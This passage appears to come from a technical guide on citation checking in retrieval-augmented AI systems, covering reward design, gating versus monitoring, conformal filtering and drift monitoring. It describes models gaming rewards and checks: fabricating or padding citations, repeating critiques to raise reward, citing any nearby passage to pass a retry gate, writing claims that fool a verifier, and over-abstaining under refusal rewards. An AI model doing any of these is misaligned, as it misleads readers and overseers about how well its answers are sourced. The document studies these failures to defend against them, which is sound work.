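The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Of the 904 pairs, 856 were ties, probably because neither answer cited anything, and each tie counted as half a win for each side. The judge chose the post-trained answer in 38 of the other 48. Forty-eight pairs are too few to show how much format and plausible names matter when two answers cite equally often. Naboulsi also added this comparison after seeing the first results.

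The experiment shows that a reward based on citation counts would favor the models that fabricate more. It doesn't show that any real reward did so, because Naboulsi never trained a model with the judge. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models are better at following instructions, so they may invent sources to comply with a prompt that requires them. Separating the two explanations would require changing only the reward during training.

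### People reward citations that support nothing

Human ratings are a common source of training rewards, so it matters whether raters notice bad citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see no citations, one or five. Some people saw links from a Google search for the answer's text, while others saw links that belonged to other participants' questions.

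Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not significant. After adjusting for demographics, relevant links raised trust by 0.39 points and random links by 0.13. The gain from random links is uncertain, partly because the analysis treats the ten ratings from each person as independent.

Participants hovered over a citation to see its web address in only 9.8% of the answers that had citations. When they checked a random link this way, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. People who check may be more skeptical to begin with, but the result fits the idea that a bad citation makes people trust an answer more mainly when they don't look at it.

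*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found the same weakness in a randomized experiment with a sample representative of the US population. Links and citations increased trust in AI search results even when they were incorrect or invented.

Models are often trained on votes between two answers, though not on trust ratings. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 such votes for *Search Arena*. Users asked their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed AI search models side by side, and chose the one they preferred. The researchers then estimated how differences between the two answers, such as length or number of citations, were related to the vote. Answers with more citations won more often, with a coefficient of 0.21 (zero would mean no relationship).

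For about 800 conversations, a language model also compared each claim with the page it cited. In predicting the vote, the number of supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29, and the number of irrelevant citations had a coefficient of 0.27. Citations that contradicted their claim had no significant relationship with the vote. Voters therefore favored answers with more irrelevant citations about as strongly as answers with more supporting ones.

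These are correlations, and longer answers won more often and have room for more citations. Models that reason before answering did well in the votes although they cited fewer sources than similar models, so people respond to more than the number of citations. Miroyan and colleagues found that answers with more citations tended to get more votes, while Ding, Facciani and colleagues found no benefit from citations beyond the first. Seeing two answers side by side may make the number of citations more noticeable.

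A developer who trained a model on votes like these would reward an irrelevant citation almost as much as a supporting one. None of the three studies trained a model this way, so it is unknown how much this would push a model to add irrelevant citations.

### Rewards that count citations

Developers can also score citations directly during reinforcement learning, but models first learn the properties that are easiest to score. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes training models for peer review. One part of the reward checked whether the citation numbers in the text matched the reference list, without duplicates or gaps. That part leveled off within about 100 training steps, as did the rewards for format and tool use. The paper describes suppressing hallucination as a different kind of task, because the model has to learn which claims the retrieved documents can support. A developer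 who saw only the total reward rise in those first steps could easily mistake correct numbering for better sourcing.

Rewarding a model only for recall can lead it to produce more output, whether or not it is relevant. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports this for written critiques, not citations. The researchers rewarded a model for matching the points in human critiques, and it learned to write far too many critiques. They then switched to F1, which also penalizes irrelevant ones. Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques, which raised its reward while its final judgments got worse. The researchers then instructed the scoring model to check for repetition.

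A model can exploit recall in the same way by citing everything, and the obvious correction is to measure precision too. But the second failure shows that a combined score can also be exploited, and the loophole may appear only after long training.

### Rewards designed against gaming

#### Scoring support claim by claim

*DR Tulu* (2025) describes a citation reward for a deep-research model that combines several of the measures above. The reward has two parts, the share of cited sources that resolve and an F1 score based on whether the cited text supports each claim. For recall, a language-model judge gives each cited claim 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A claim without a citation gets 0 if it needs one and 1 if it doesn't.

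The precision half discourages citing everything. But the last rule has the same flaw as LongCite's metric, because it gives full recall to filler sentences that need no citation. In the six-sentence example, adding four such sentences would raise average recall from 4 of 6 to 8 of 10.

#### Coverage with a redundancy penalty

Zhang, Fan and colleagues call it "citation hacking" when an agent cites every retrieved document to maximize coverage. Their coverage score is the share of the facts needed for the answer that appear in the cited documents, whereas citation coverage can also mean a count of cited sentences. A judge model compares the citations with a prepared list of those facts. It also assigns a redundancy penalty of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1, with 1 meaning that more than about half of the citations are repetitive or irrelevant.

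The agent writes 16 answers to each question, and training makes the better ones more likely. The score that decides which are better is

score = 2 × W(outcome) + 3 × W(coverage) − 1 × W(redundancy)

W rescales each part by subtracting its average across the group of answers and dividing by its standard deviation. The outcome part rewards correct answers and, in some cases, refusals.

The weights matter a great deal. In a simplified group of four answers with equal outcomes, two cite a few documents and cover half of the needed facts with no redundancy, while the other two cite everything, cover all the facts and get the full redundancy penalty. After rescaling, the first two have −1 for both coverage and redundancy, and the other two have +1 for both. Coverage has a weight of 3 and redundancy is subtracted with a weight of 1, so the selective answers score −3 + 1 = −2 and the answers that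 cite everything score 3 − 1 = +2. Because of the rescaling, the gap would be the same if citing everything raised coverage only from 90% to 100%.

The penalty determines which kind of answer scores higher only when both kinds cover the same facts. An answer that cites just the necessary documents would score higher than either, so training may still produce such answers. The paper's results concern accuracy and refusals, so they don't show how often the agents cited too much or whether the penalty helped. The method also needs a list of the necessary facts, which a training set can provide but a live system can't.

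#### Evidence that connects to the answer

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, tested a stricter design, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR). It uses questions that take several steps to answer, such as which university the author of a certain prize-winning novel attended. Before training, a language model breaks each question into simple statements with blanks: this novel won the prize, this person wrote the novel, this person attended this university. A judge model then scores the agent's final response in three steps:

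1. It checks whether the response names the novel, the author and the university.
2. It checks whether the cited pages support each completed statement.
3. It keeps only the supported statements that connect to the final answer, directly or through other supported statements.

The CaRR score is the share of statements that pass all three steps. If an agent found the right novel and cited a good source for the prize but guessed a university, the statement about the prize would not count. The researchers also count at most 20 cited pages per response to stop agents from citing pages in bulk.

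An agent gets credit for its citations only if its final answer is correct:

reward = 0.7 × outcome + 0.3 × outcome × (CaRR score / best CaRR score in the group)

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with half the CaRR score of the best answer in its group gets 0.85, and a wrong answer gets 0 however good its citations are.

The researchers trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters and tested them on four sets of difficult search questions. With the larger of two limits on input length, the citation-aware reward raised the small model's average accuracy by 8.0 percentage points over answer-only reinforcement learning, and the large model's by 6.0.

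They also trained versions of the small model with parts of the design removed or changed. The averages below are calculated from their published results.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Example searches only, no reinforcement learning | 30.3% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 28.7% |
| Full citation-aware reward | 36.6% |
| Without the check that the response names everything | 34.3% |
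| Without the check that evidence connects to the answer | 31.9% |
| With citation credit for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

Without the connection check, the agents learned to find things that fit single statements but had nothing to do with the final answer. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to citing trivia. The judge still checked support, and the irrelevant statements earned credit because they were well supported.

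Giving citation credit to wrong answers did more harm, leaving the model less accurate than before reinforcement learning. Increasing the weight of the citation part of the reward from 0.3 to 0.5 also reduced accuracy, to 32.4%. Zhang, Lv and colleagues think the larger weight distracted the model from finding the right answer.

On questions that all versions of the large model could finish, the version with the citation-aware reward cited 4.3 pages on average and satisfied 5.2 of about 10 statements. The answer-only version cited 3.5 pages and satisfied 4.0. Agents that cite four pages are not gaming the reward by citing in bulk, and the cap of 20 probably no longer mattered. The judge used for these counts agreed with people on 95% of 164 statements, but those statements came from only ten responses.

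The reward has no precision term. The judge compares the statements with all the cited pages together, so an agent is not penalized for putting a citation on the wrong sentence or adding a few useless ones. CaRR also depends on questions with a short, known answer and a structure that a model can break into steps. The researchers also tested their agents on open-ended research reports, and the reports' quality scores improved. Those scores covered qualities such as insight and readability, but not whether each citation supported its sentence.

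### Retrying until a gate passes

A system that retries failed answers can learn to pass its own citation check without better sourcing, even with no training. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, withholding those that the 80% coverage rule flagged would lower the share of bad answers users saw from 20% to 16%.

Now suppose the system returns each flagged answer to the model with an instruction to add the missing citations. The model could comply most easily by leaving the claims unchanged and citing the nearest plausible passage for each. Coverage would then be very high and all 1,000 answers would pass, but 20% of them would be bad, the same as with no gate.

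Asking for a fresh draft without that instruction is safer, but it helps only if the new draft is less likely to be bad. If the search found no useful documents, every draft may contain the same unsupported claim. In the example, a bad answer has a 30% chance of failing the check. If each draft is equally bad and its coverage varies independently, the chance that three drafts in a row fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. A gate that stops 60 of the 200 bad answers on the first attempt would stop only about 5 if it allowed three attempts.

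Retries make more sense when the system also tries to fix the problem, for example by running a new search for the uncited claim or deleting that claim. The support check then has to run again, since the revised answer can contain new errors. If the system stores only the final draft, the operator loses the useful warning from the first draft's low coverage score.

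## Which citation checks should block an answer

An operator can run a citation check as a gate, which stops or changes an answer before the user sees it, or as a monitor, which records the result and lets the answer through. A gate can keep bad answers from users, but it will also withhold or change good ones when the check raises a false alarm. The choice depends on how often a failed check is a false alarm and how much worse it is to show a bad answer than to withhold a good one.

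### What each mistake costs

Suppose a system writes 10,000 answers, of which 2,000 are bad because they contain an unsupported claim that could change what the user does. A coverage gate withholds answers with too few cited sentences and catches 30% of the bad ones, as in the earlier labeled sample. A support gate uses a verifier and catches 80%. Each gate also withholds 10% of the good answers.

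| | No gate | Coverage gate | Support gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers withheld | 0 | 600 | 1,600 |
| Good answers withheld | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Answers shown | 10,000 | 8,600 | 7,600 |
| Bad answers shown | 2,000 | 1,400 | 400 |
| Share of shown answers that are bad | 20% | 16.3% | 5.3% |

The coverage gate withholds 1,400 answers, more than half of them good, and 16.3% of the answers users see are still bad. The support gate withholds 1,000 more answers, all of them bad.

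To decide whether either gate is worth running, the operator has to estimate two losses:

- L_bad is how much worse it is to show a bad answer than to use the fallback, such as a message that the system found nothing.
- L_block is how much worse the fallback is than showing a good answer.

Let *p* be the probability that an answer is bad. Showing the answer has an expected loss of *p* × L_bad, and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × L_block. Blocking is therefore better when

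*p* × L_bad > (1 − *p*) × L_block

which rearranges to

*p* > L_block / (L_bad + L_block)

If showing a bad answer is as harmful as blocking a good one, the operator should block an answer only when it is more likely bad than good. Of the answers the support gate flags, 67% are bad, so blocking them makes sense. Only 43% of the answers the coverage gate flags are bad, so the operator should show them.

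The table gives the total loss over the 10,000 answers, counting each good answer withheld as 1.

| L_bad / L_block | Show everything | Coverage gate | Support gate | Withhold everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,200 | 1,200 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 14,800 | 4,800 | 8,000 |
| 25 | 50,000 | 35,800 | 10,800 | 8,000 |

High stakes do not justify using the coverage gate, because it lets through too many bad answers. If the loss from showing a bad answer (L_bad) is ten times the loss from withholding a good one (L_block), showing answers is worthwhile only when fewer than 9% of them are bad. Of the answers that pass the coverage gate, 16.3% are bad, so the operator would lose less by withholding every answer. In this example, the coverage gate is better than both showing everything and withholding everything only if L_bad is between 1.3 and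 5.1 times L_block. For the support gate, the range is 0.5 to 18.

The support gate also takes money and time to run. At a ratio of 3, it saves 3,000 units more than the coverage gate, or 0.3 per answer, so it is the better choice as long as verifying an answer costs less than 30% as much as withholding a good one.

### Decisions for each check

| Failed check | What the failure proves | Use | Fallback | Easiest way to pass without better sourcing |
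|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cited document is not in the retrieval log | The reader has nothing to follow | Gate | Remove the citation and check the claim against the retrieved documents | Cite a real but irrelevant document |
| The web address does not exist | The reader cannot open the page | Gate, once confirmed | Link to an archived copy, or find another source | Cite any page that loads |
| The quotation is not in the source | The source does not contain those words | Gate | Insert the exact passage and check support again | Quote real text that does not establish the claim |
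| The answer has no citation | The reader has no source for it | Gate only where policy requires a source | Search again, or abstain | Attach any retrieved document |
| Coverage is below a threshold | Some sentences have no citation of their own | Monitor | None for the single answer | Cite everything, or merge sentences |
| The cited text does not support the claim | The verifier found no support | Gate where the error rate is known | Search again, then remove or label the claim | Copy the source, or write what the verifier tends to accept |

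Tests of reliance are missing from the table because they need repeated runs or access to the model's internals. An operator can use them before releasing a system, but not on each live answer.

#### Citations that lead nowhere

When the bookshop's assistant cites document 9 but the system retrieved only four documents, the failed check is a false alarm only if the parser or the log has a bug. Removing the marker doesn't deprive the user of a source, since it didn't point to any retrieved document.

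Web addresses need more care because a broken one may once have worked. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that 5% to 18% of the addresses cited by ten models and agents did not work. Between 3% and 13% of all cited addresses had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and were probably invented. The other broken addresses had once been real pages. About 65% of the broken addresses from OpenAI's deep-research agent had once worked, but none of those from four OpenAI search models had.

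Many websites also refuse requests from programs. On a larger set of expert questions, 6.6% to 17.0% of all cited addresses refused such requests, depending on the model, and 99.7% of those pages were live when the researchers opened them in a real browser. Only 8.2% of addresses on those questions were broken. A gate that treated every failed request as an invented source could therefore be wrong more often than right. It should block an answer only when the server reports that the page does not exist and no archived copy turns up. Even then it could be wrong, because the archive is incomplete.

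The gate should also act on individual citations rather than the whole answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep-research agent cited 113 URLs per question, of which 13.3% were probably invented. That is about 15 per report, so a gate that blocked any report with an invented URL would block nearly every report.

Retrying works well for this fault because the program can give the model the exact error. When the researchers gave models a link checker and let them correct their own citations, the share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds, so retries need a limit. The experiment didn't test whether the new pages supported the claims, so each replacement also needs a support check.

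#### Altered quotations

A text search that ignores formatting differences can show with near certainty that a quotation is not in its source. Requiring an exact match would block answers over many harmless differences, as Claude Haiku 4.5's quotes in the clinical test showed.

An altered quotation is worth blocking even when the claim is right, because readers take quotation marks to mean that the words come from the source. The program can often repair the quotation easily by finding the closest passage in the cited section and inserting it word for word. If the corrected quotation no longer supports the claim, the support check will usually detect that.

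#### Missing citations

An answer without citations may still be correct. Uncited health overviews scored about as well as cited ones against physicians' criteria. But without a citation, the reader can't verify the answer from a source. Blocking uncited answers makes sense where an operator has promised that readers can always verify them.

arc42, a project that publishes templates for documenting software, gives an example of such a policy for a customer-support assistant. Every answer that contains factual claims about products, billing, cancellation or accounts must have at least one link to an approved document. An operator can guarantee 100% only by stopping the answers that fail, so this part needs a gate. The same policy requires that sources support at least 98% of factual claims in a weekly set of at least 500 questions, which is a job for a monitor.

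The policy also allows no unsupported claims about subjects such as prices and legal terms in the answers that reviewers sample. But even if reviewers find none in 500 random answers, up to about 0.6% of all answers could still contain one. An operator who can't tolerate any such claims has to check every answer on those subjects.

The blocking check must exempt greetings, refusals and questions to the user. When an answer fails the check, the system should search again or abstain rather than tell the model to add a link.

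#### Low coverage

A coverage threshold flags too many good answers and misses too many bad ones to be used for blocking individual answers. In the earlier labeled sample, an answer with coverage below 50% was as likely to be bad as one the support gate flags here, but this threshold caught only 10% of the bad answers, so it would add little to a support gate.

If a verifier is too expensive to run on every answer, the operator can still use low coverage to choose which answers to verify, along with a random sample of the others. A false alarm then leads to an extra verifier call instead of blocking a good answer.

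#### Failed support checks

The support check compares the claim with the source, so it has the best chance of catching bad answers that look well cited. But it is wrong more often than a lookup, so the operator needs to know its error rate on the system where it will run.

If one failed claim blocks a whole answer, the chance of wrongly blocking it rises with the number of claims. The classifier that Agnoli and colleagues used on health answers rejected 24% of the statements that people judged supported. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly reject at least one claim in 93% of answers with ten supported claims. To keep false alarms to 10% of such answers, as in the cost example, a verifier could wrongly reject only about 1% of supported claims. For long answers, it is usually better to act on the failed claim than to block the whole answer.

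A failed check also doesn't prove that a claim is false. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* criticizes existing methods for labeling correct statements as hallucinations when the retrieved text doesn't explicitly support them. An operator who promises sourced answers should still act when a statement lacks that support, but marking it "not found in our documents" may be fairer than deleting it.

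Contradictions should have a separate outcome. The method in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) collects passages that support a claim and passages that refute it, each above a strength threshold set on labeled examples. It abstains if both groups are empty or if the strongest passages on each side are too close in strength. It would probably withhold the claim about the bookshop's return limit, since the two documents conflict, and a person could then find out which one is current.

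A support gate has to be fast, which limits what it can do. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), which presents a verifier for a live RAG system, describes language models as too slow and costly for interactive checks, and says small classifiers often miss evidence outside the shortened passages they read. When the passages are short enough, a small classifier may be sufficient. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that entailment classifiers filtered claims in biographies at least as well as language-model judges. The paper describes the saving in computation as more than 100 times, but by its figures the smallest classifier uses about 29 times less computation than the less compute-intensive judge for the same amount of text.

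### What the system does instead

The fallback affects whether a gate is worth having. If a bad claim does three times as much harm as withholding a good answer, the operator should withhold the answer when the probability of a bad claim exceeds 25%. Removing only the doubtful claim might do a tenth as much harm as withholding the whole answer, which would lower the threshold to about 3%.

Removing unsupported text can leave a reference to a deleted sentence, or take out a condition that made the remaining advice safe. In the clinical test's aspirin example, deleting only the unsupported 12-week start would leave advice that seems to apply at any stage of pregnancy. The program should remove a recommendation and its conditions together, then run its checks again on the edited answer.

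#### Predicting support to trigger a fallback

A system can trigger its fallback whenever it predicts that the retrieved passages do not support the answer. Filice and colleagues tested two ways to predict this on six models and three sets of short factual questions. A model can judge whether the passages contain an answer before it responds, or the system can write the answer first and then check it against the passages. Checking afterwards gave a better average F1 score for all six models, by 0.2 to 4.2 points. An instruction to reply "don't know" when the passages lack an answer did nearly as well with the two largest models, but the instruction has no threshold to adjust, so an operator can't make it stricter for medical questions.

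The researchers then tested what to do with the answers that failed:

- **Answer from memory.** The model answers again without the passages. On biomedical questions, half of which had no useful passage, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B by 10.4% when the system checked after answering, and by 7.4% when it checked before. On the other two sets, where about 82% of questions had a useful passage, most models gained little or nothing.
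- **Switch to a larger model.** The system uses a small model and sends only the failed answers to an expensive one. Better predictions gave more accuracy for the same number of switches.
- **Abstain selectively.** The system combines the support prediction with the model's own estimate that it is right, and answers only when the combined score is high enough. On Natural Questions and the biomedical set, this gave a better trade-off between accuracy and questions answered than the model's estimate alone.

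Answering from memory may improve accuracy, but it leaves the reader without sources. An operator who promises sources would have to label such an answer clearly or not use it.

Filice and colleagues also prove that a check with better precision and recall gives a better overall system if the fallback works equally well whether an answer passes or fails. They acknowledge that this condition doesn't always hold. For example, a larger model may do badly on the same questions as the small one if the search found nothing useful for either. Their questions had short answers that a single passage could support, so the results may not apply to long answers, which can be only partly supported.

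#### Abstaining and asking a person

Refusing to answer is the safest fallback for a single claim, but it can do the most damage to a service because a system can pass every check by refusing. In training experiments by Zhang, Fan and colleagues, agents that had first practiced on example searches got 56% of their attempted answers right without a reward for refusing. With a fixed refusal reward of 0.8, they got 75% right but refused 44% of questions, so their correct answers fell from 55% to 43% of all questions. With a reward adjusted to each question's difficulty, they got 66% of attempted answers right, refused 19% of questions, and answered 53% of all questions correctly. The researchers warn that refusals could fall mostly on subjects that models know least about, such as minority cultures.

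Sending an answer to a human reviewer avoids some of these losses but takes time. If each review took five minutes, the 2,400 answers that the support gate withholds would take 200 hours. Human review is therefore better suited to contradictions and high-stakes claims than to every failed check.

### Limiting the share of unsupported claims

A support gate needs a threshold for the verifier's score. *CiteGuard: Conformal False-Discovery Control for Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (ICML 2026) bases this threshold on the share of unsupported claims the operator will accept. The method is unrelated to the citation checker of the same name by Choi and colleagues.

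CiteGuard starts from the assumption that each claim is unsupported and converts the verifier's score into a p-value, which measures how unusual that score would be for an unsupported claim. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, explain how to obtain p-values from labeled examples. A simple version uses *n* claims that people have found to be unsupported:

p-value = (1 + number of those claims that score at least as high as the new one) / (*n* + 1)

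A low p-value for each claim is not enough. Jin and Candès give the example of a search for HIV drugs in which only 3% of the compounds worked. Selecting each compound at 90% confidence produced a shortlist in which about four out of five did not work, because so many candidates were bad. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure corrects for this by using all the p-values together.

Suppose the bookshop's answer contains five claims, the operator has 199 unsupported examples, and the accepted share (α) is 10%. The program sorts the claims by p-value and gives each a limit of rank × α / 5. The scores are invented.

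| Rank | Claim | Unsupported examples scoring as high | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customers can return printed books within 30 days | 0 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 2 | The shop refunds the full price | 8 | 0.045 | 0.04 |
| 3 | The refund goes to the original card | 10 | 0.055 | 0.06 |
| 4 | Refunds arrive within three days | 39 | 0.200 | 0.08 |
| 5 | Return postage is free | 119 | 0.600 | 0.10 |

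Row 3 is the last row with a p-value within its limit. The program keeps that claim and every claim above it, including the one in row 2, even though its p-value exceeded its limit. It withholds the claims about refund times and postage.

The procedure can fail when the scores depend on one another in certain ways, and claims in one answer often share a passage, which can make their scores dependent. CiteGuard can also use the stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which works under any such dependence. With five claims, it divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.28. Only the first claim would pass, and the customer would lose two correct ones.

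#### Results and the meaning of the guarantee

On FEVER and Natural Questions, CiteGuard cut the unsupported share of accepted claims from 28–31% to below 10%, with its limit α set at 10%, and kept 86–92% of the supported claims. If 300 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, keeping 90% of the supported ones and meeting the 10% limit means removing at least 230 unsupported claims and 70 supported ones. These removal rates are close to those of the support gate in the cost example, which catches 80% of bad cases and 10% of good ones.

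The limit applies to the average across answers, so one of the three claims kept in the bookshop's answer could be unsupported without violating the guarantee. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does not bound the actual share of errors in a given selection. The guarantee also fails if someone chooses the threshold after seeing the results, so an operator should fix α in advance. An answer with no claims left counts as having no errors, so the operator should also report how many answers end up empty.

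The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the labeled examples and the new claims behave as if they had been shuffled together from one pool. A new model, a changed document collection or a different mix of questions can break this assumption. It can also break if a model learns to write unsupported claims that score well with the verifier, because the old examples then make those claims look more trustworthy than they are.

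Chen and colleagues tested such changes on a related method, conformal factuality, which aims for a chosen probability that every claim left in an answer is correct. When they set its threshold on claims written by a different model, accuracy could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics. Accuracy also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the labeled examples restored accuracy to the target but left many more answers empty.

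#### When a filter leaves almost nothing

Requiring every remaining claim to have support is much stricter than limiting the average share without it, especially for long answers.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured how much filtering removes from the answers of a search agent based on GPT-6 Luna. Without a filter, 65% of its answers on Natural Questions were fully supported. With a 95% target, only 17% of answers kept any content, and 89% of those were fully supported. Out of every 100 answers, the filter therefore cut the number with an unsupported claim from about 35 to 2, but emptied at least 50 that had been fully supported. On another question set, 51% of answers kept some content.

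Counting empty answers as successes hides this. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports that 96% of GPT-4o mini's filtered answers on Natural Questions met the standard. But 90% of the answers were empty, and only 72% of the rest had full support.

Both tests used a crude score based on how similar the claim, passage and search query were, so a proper verifier might keep more claims. Each threshold also came from only 30 questions. With a sample that small, a 95% target sets the threshold by the highest-scoring unsupported claim, so one odd example can cause every claim to be removed from most answers.

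### Law and medicine

The case for stricter gates in law and medicine is that a bad answer can do far more harm than a missing one, and readers often can't spot the error. In 2023, a court sanctioned a New York attorney who had filed a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had invented. A quick lookup in a case database would have caught them. Medical links also fail unusually often. In the test of web addresses described above, 17.4% of the links Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited on healthcare questions were broken, compared with 4.0% on mathematics.

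Withholding an answer can also do serious harm. Among the health overviews that Agnoli and colleagues collected, a presence gate would have removed the largest share on high-risk questions, although overviews on those questions usually told people correctly when to seek emergency care. A parent whose child has hit their head may be better off with an uncited instruction to call a doctor than with no answer. High stakes raise both L_bad and L_block, so they don't by themselves lower the threshold for blocking.

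Verifiers may also be least reliable on these subjects. AI labels matched human ones much less often on expert questions than on short factual claims. Ye, Pan and Li note in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* that a single threshold for all questions gives a guarantee only on average, and can protect users too little on hard questions. An operator would need to label medical or legal examples separately before trusting a support gate on those subjects.

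Stricter gating is easiest to defend for claims people act on directly, such as a dose, a filing deadline or a court's decision. If such a claim fails the check, the system can show the relevant passage from the guideline or judgment instead of its own wording, and refer the question to a professional. Emergency advice that experts have written and approved in advance should bypass the citation gate, so a missing citation marker can't suppress it.

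## How to monitor citation signals over time

Low coverage is a poor reason to block a single answer, but a change in average coverage can show that something has happened to the system. The cause is hard to identify. Users may have started asking longer questions, the search index may have failed, someone may have edited the prompt, or the provider may have changed the model without notice.

Established monitoring methods offer limited help. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, says best practices are at an early stage and lists detecting drift, a gradual change in how a system behaves, among the challenges. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, concludes that existing methods are better at detecting visible changes than at showing whether those changes matter. Citation counts have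 the same weakness, so operators also need people to check a sample of answers.

### What to log

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a log of retrieval and citations should contain the documents the system retrieved, the text it passed to the model from each, and the citations the model produced. A monitor also needs the results of its own checks and the version of every component. The table shows a log entry for the bookshop's answer about returns.

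| Logged item | Bookshop's answer | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Time, topic, risk level and length | Returns, low risk, eight sentences | Changes in what users ask |
| Retrieved documents and the text passed on | Documents 1 to 4 | Search faults |
| Citation markers and their sentences | 1, 2, 3 and 9 | Changes in format or placement |
| Result of each lookup | Three resolved, one failed | Invented sources, parser bugs |
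| Sentences needing a citation, and those with one | 6 and 4 | Changes in coverage |
| Citations per sentence needing one | 4 / 6 = 0.67 | Padding |
| Whether the system abstained | No | Coverage that rises because the system answers less |
| Versions of the model, prompt, search index, parser and verifier | One label for each | Changes that coincide with an update |

The log should store counts as well as percentages. An operator can later add up the counts for any group of answers, but a stored figure of 67% doesn't show whether it came from three sentences or thirty. The log should also distinguish a search that found nothing from one that crashed.

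Version labels don't reveal every model change, because a provider can replace the model behind an unchanged name. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems that guards against this. After each run, it saves the name of the judging model, the mean and median scores, the share of items that triggered an alert and the number of items. It then compares these figures with those from earlier runs.

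### Breakdowns by topic, risk and length

Average coverage can change even if the system cites exactly as before. Suppose short answers have 90% coverage and long ones 60%. If long answers grow from 20% to 50% of all answers, average coverage falls from 84% to 75%.

An average can also hide a real fault. If a topic makes up 5% of answers and its share of unsupported claims doubles from 10% to 20%, the overall share rises only from 10% to 10.5%. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a mild drop in quality within one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop at any of three sampling rates, while one that tracked each topic separately could. The data were ratings of chatbot answers, not citation checks, but averaging would dilute a citation fault in the same way.

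High-risk questions deserve their own chart even if they are rare. In the health audit, overviews for high-risk questions were nearly three times as likely to have no citation as those for low-risk ones.

Comparing a topic with its own past is safer than comparing it with other topics, because a checker may reach some kinds of sources more easily than others. When Naboulsi had a language-model judge recheck 6,852 citations that databases had confirmed, the judge couldn't settle 3.6% of the medical ones (101 citations) and 2.1% of the academic ones. For at least 27 of those 101, a website had refused access, according to the judge's output.

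Each breakdown also needs enough answers and adds another chance of a false alarm, so an operator should choose a few breakdowns in advance instead of searching dozens of charts for one that has moved.

### Reading several signals together

Signals that change together narrow down the possible causes. The table gives a likely explanation for each combination, but the operator still has to confirm it by reading some of the answers.

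| What moved | Likely cause | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage up, supported coverage flat | Gaming or a prompt change | The newly cited sentences, and the prompt's history |
| Coverage down, more searches returning nothing | A search fault | Test questions whose documents are known to exist |
| Precision down, citations per claim up | Padding | Sentences with the most citations |
| Coverage up, abstentions up | The system answers fewer hard questions | The questions it now declines |
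| Coverage down, answers longer | Different questions, or a wordier model | Coverage among answers of similar length |
| Support down, coverage and working links steady | The model misreads its sources, or the verifier has changed | A sample checked by hand |

Suppose an operator adds "cite every sentence" to the prompt. Before the change, 700 of 1,000 claims carry one citation each, and the cited source supports 600 of them. Afterwards, 900 carry a citation and 605 are supported. Coverage rises from 70% to 90%, but supported coverage rises only from 60% to 60.5%, because the 200 extra citations bring a net gain of just five supported claims. Precision falls from 86% to 67%. The dashboard looks better after the change, even though readers now get 195 more citations that don't support their claims.

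*Re:CAP* (2026), which audits retrieval in RAG systems, offers a rule for locating faults. If a measure changes by more than it normally varies between identical runs, and the rest of the pipeline is unchanged, the cause is probably a retrieval change, such as a refreshed index or new documents. To apply this rule, the operator needs to know how much the measure normally varies.

### Variation when nothing has changed

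On the open web, a search engine's citations vary a lot between runs. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent about 200 questions on each of three consumer topics to Gemini, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Perplexity once a day for nine days. For each question, he used Jaccard similarity to compare the websites cited in different runs. This is the number of sites in both lists divided by the number in either.

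| Search engine | Median similarity between runs | Pairs of runs citing exactly the same sites |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.29 to 0.31 | 0.1% or less |
| SearchGPT | 0.33 to 0.40 | 5% to 8% |
| Perplexity | 0.50 | 3% to 5% |

Most of the cited pages that Sielinski could read had not changed between days, so new content doesn't explain the variation. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) reported a similar result with 32 Swiss consumer questions and four AI search products. Average similarity was about as low between runs within 24 hours (0.32 to 0.43) as from one day to the next (0.34 to 0.42), so most of the apparent daily change was noise.

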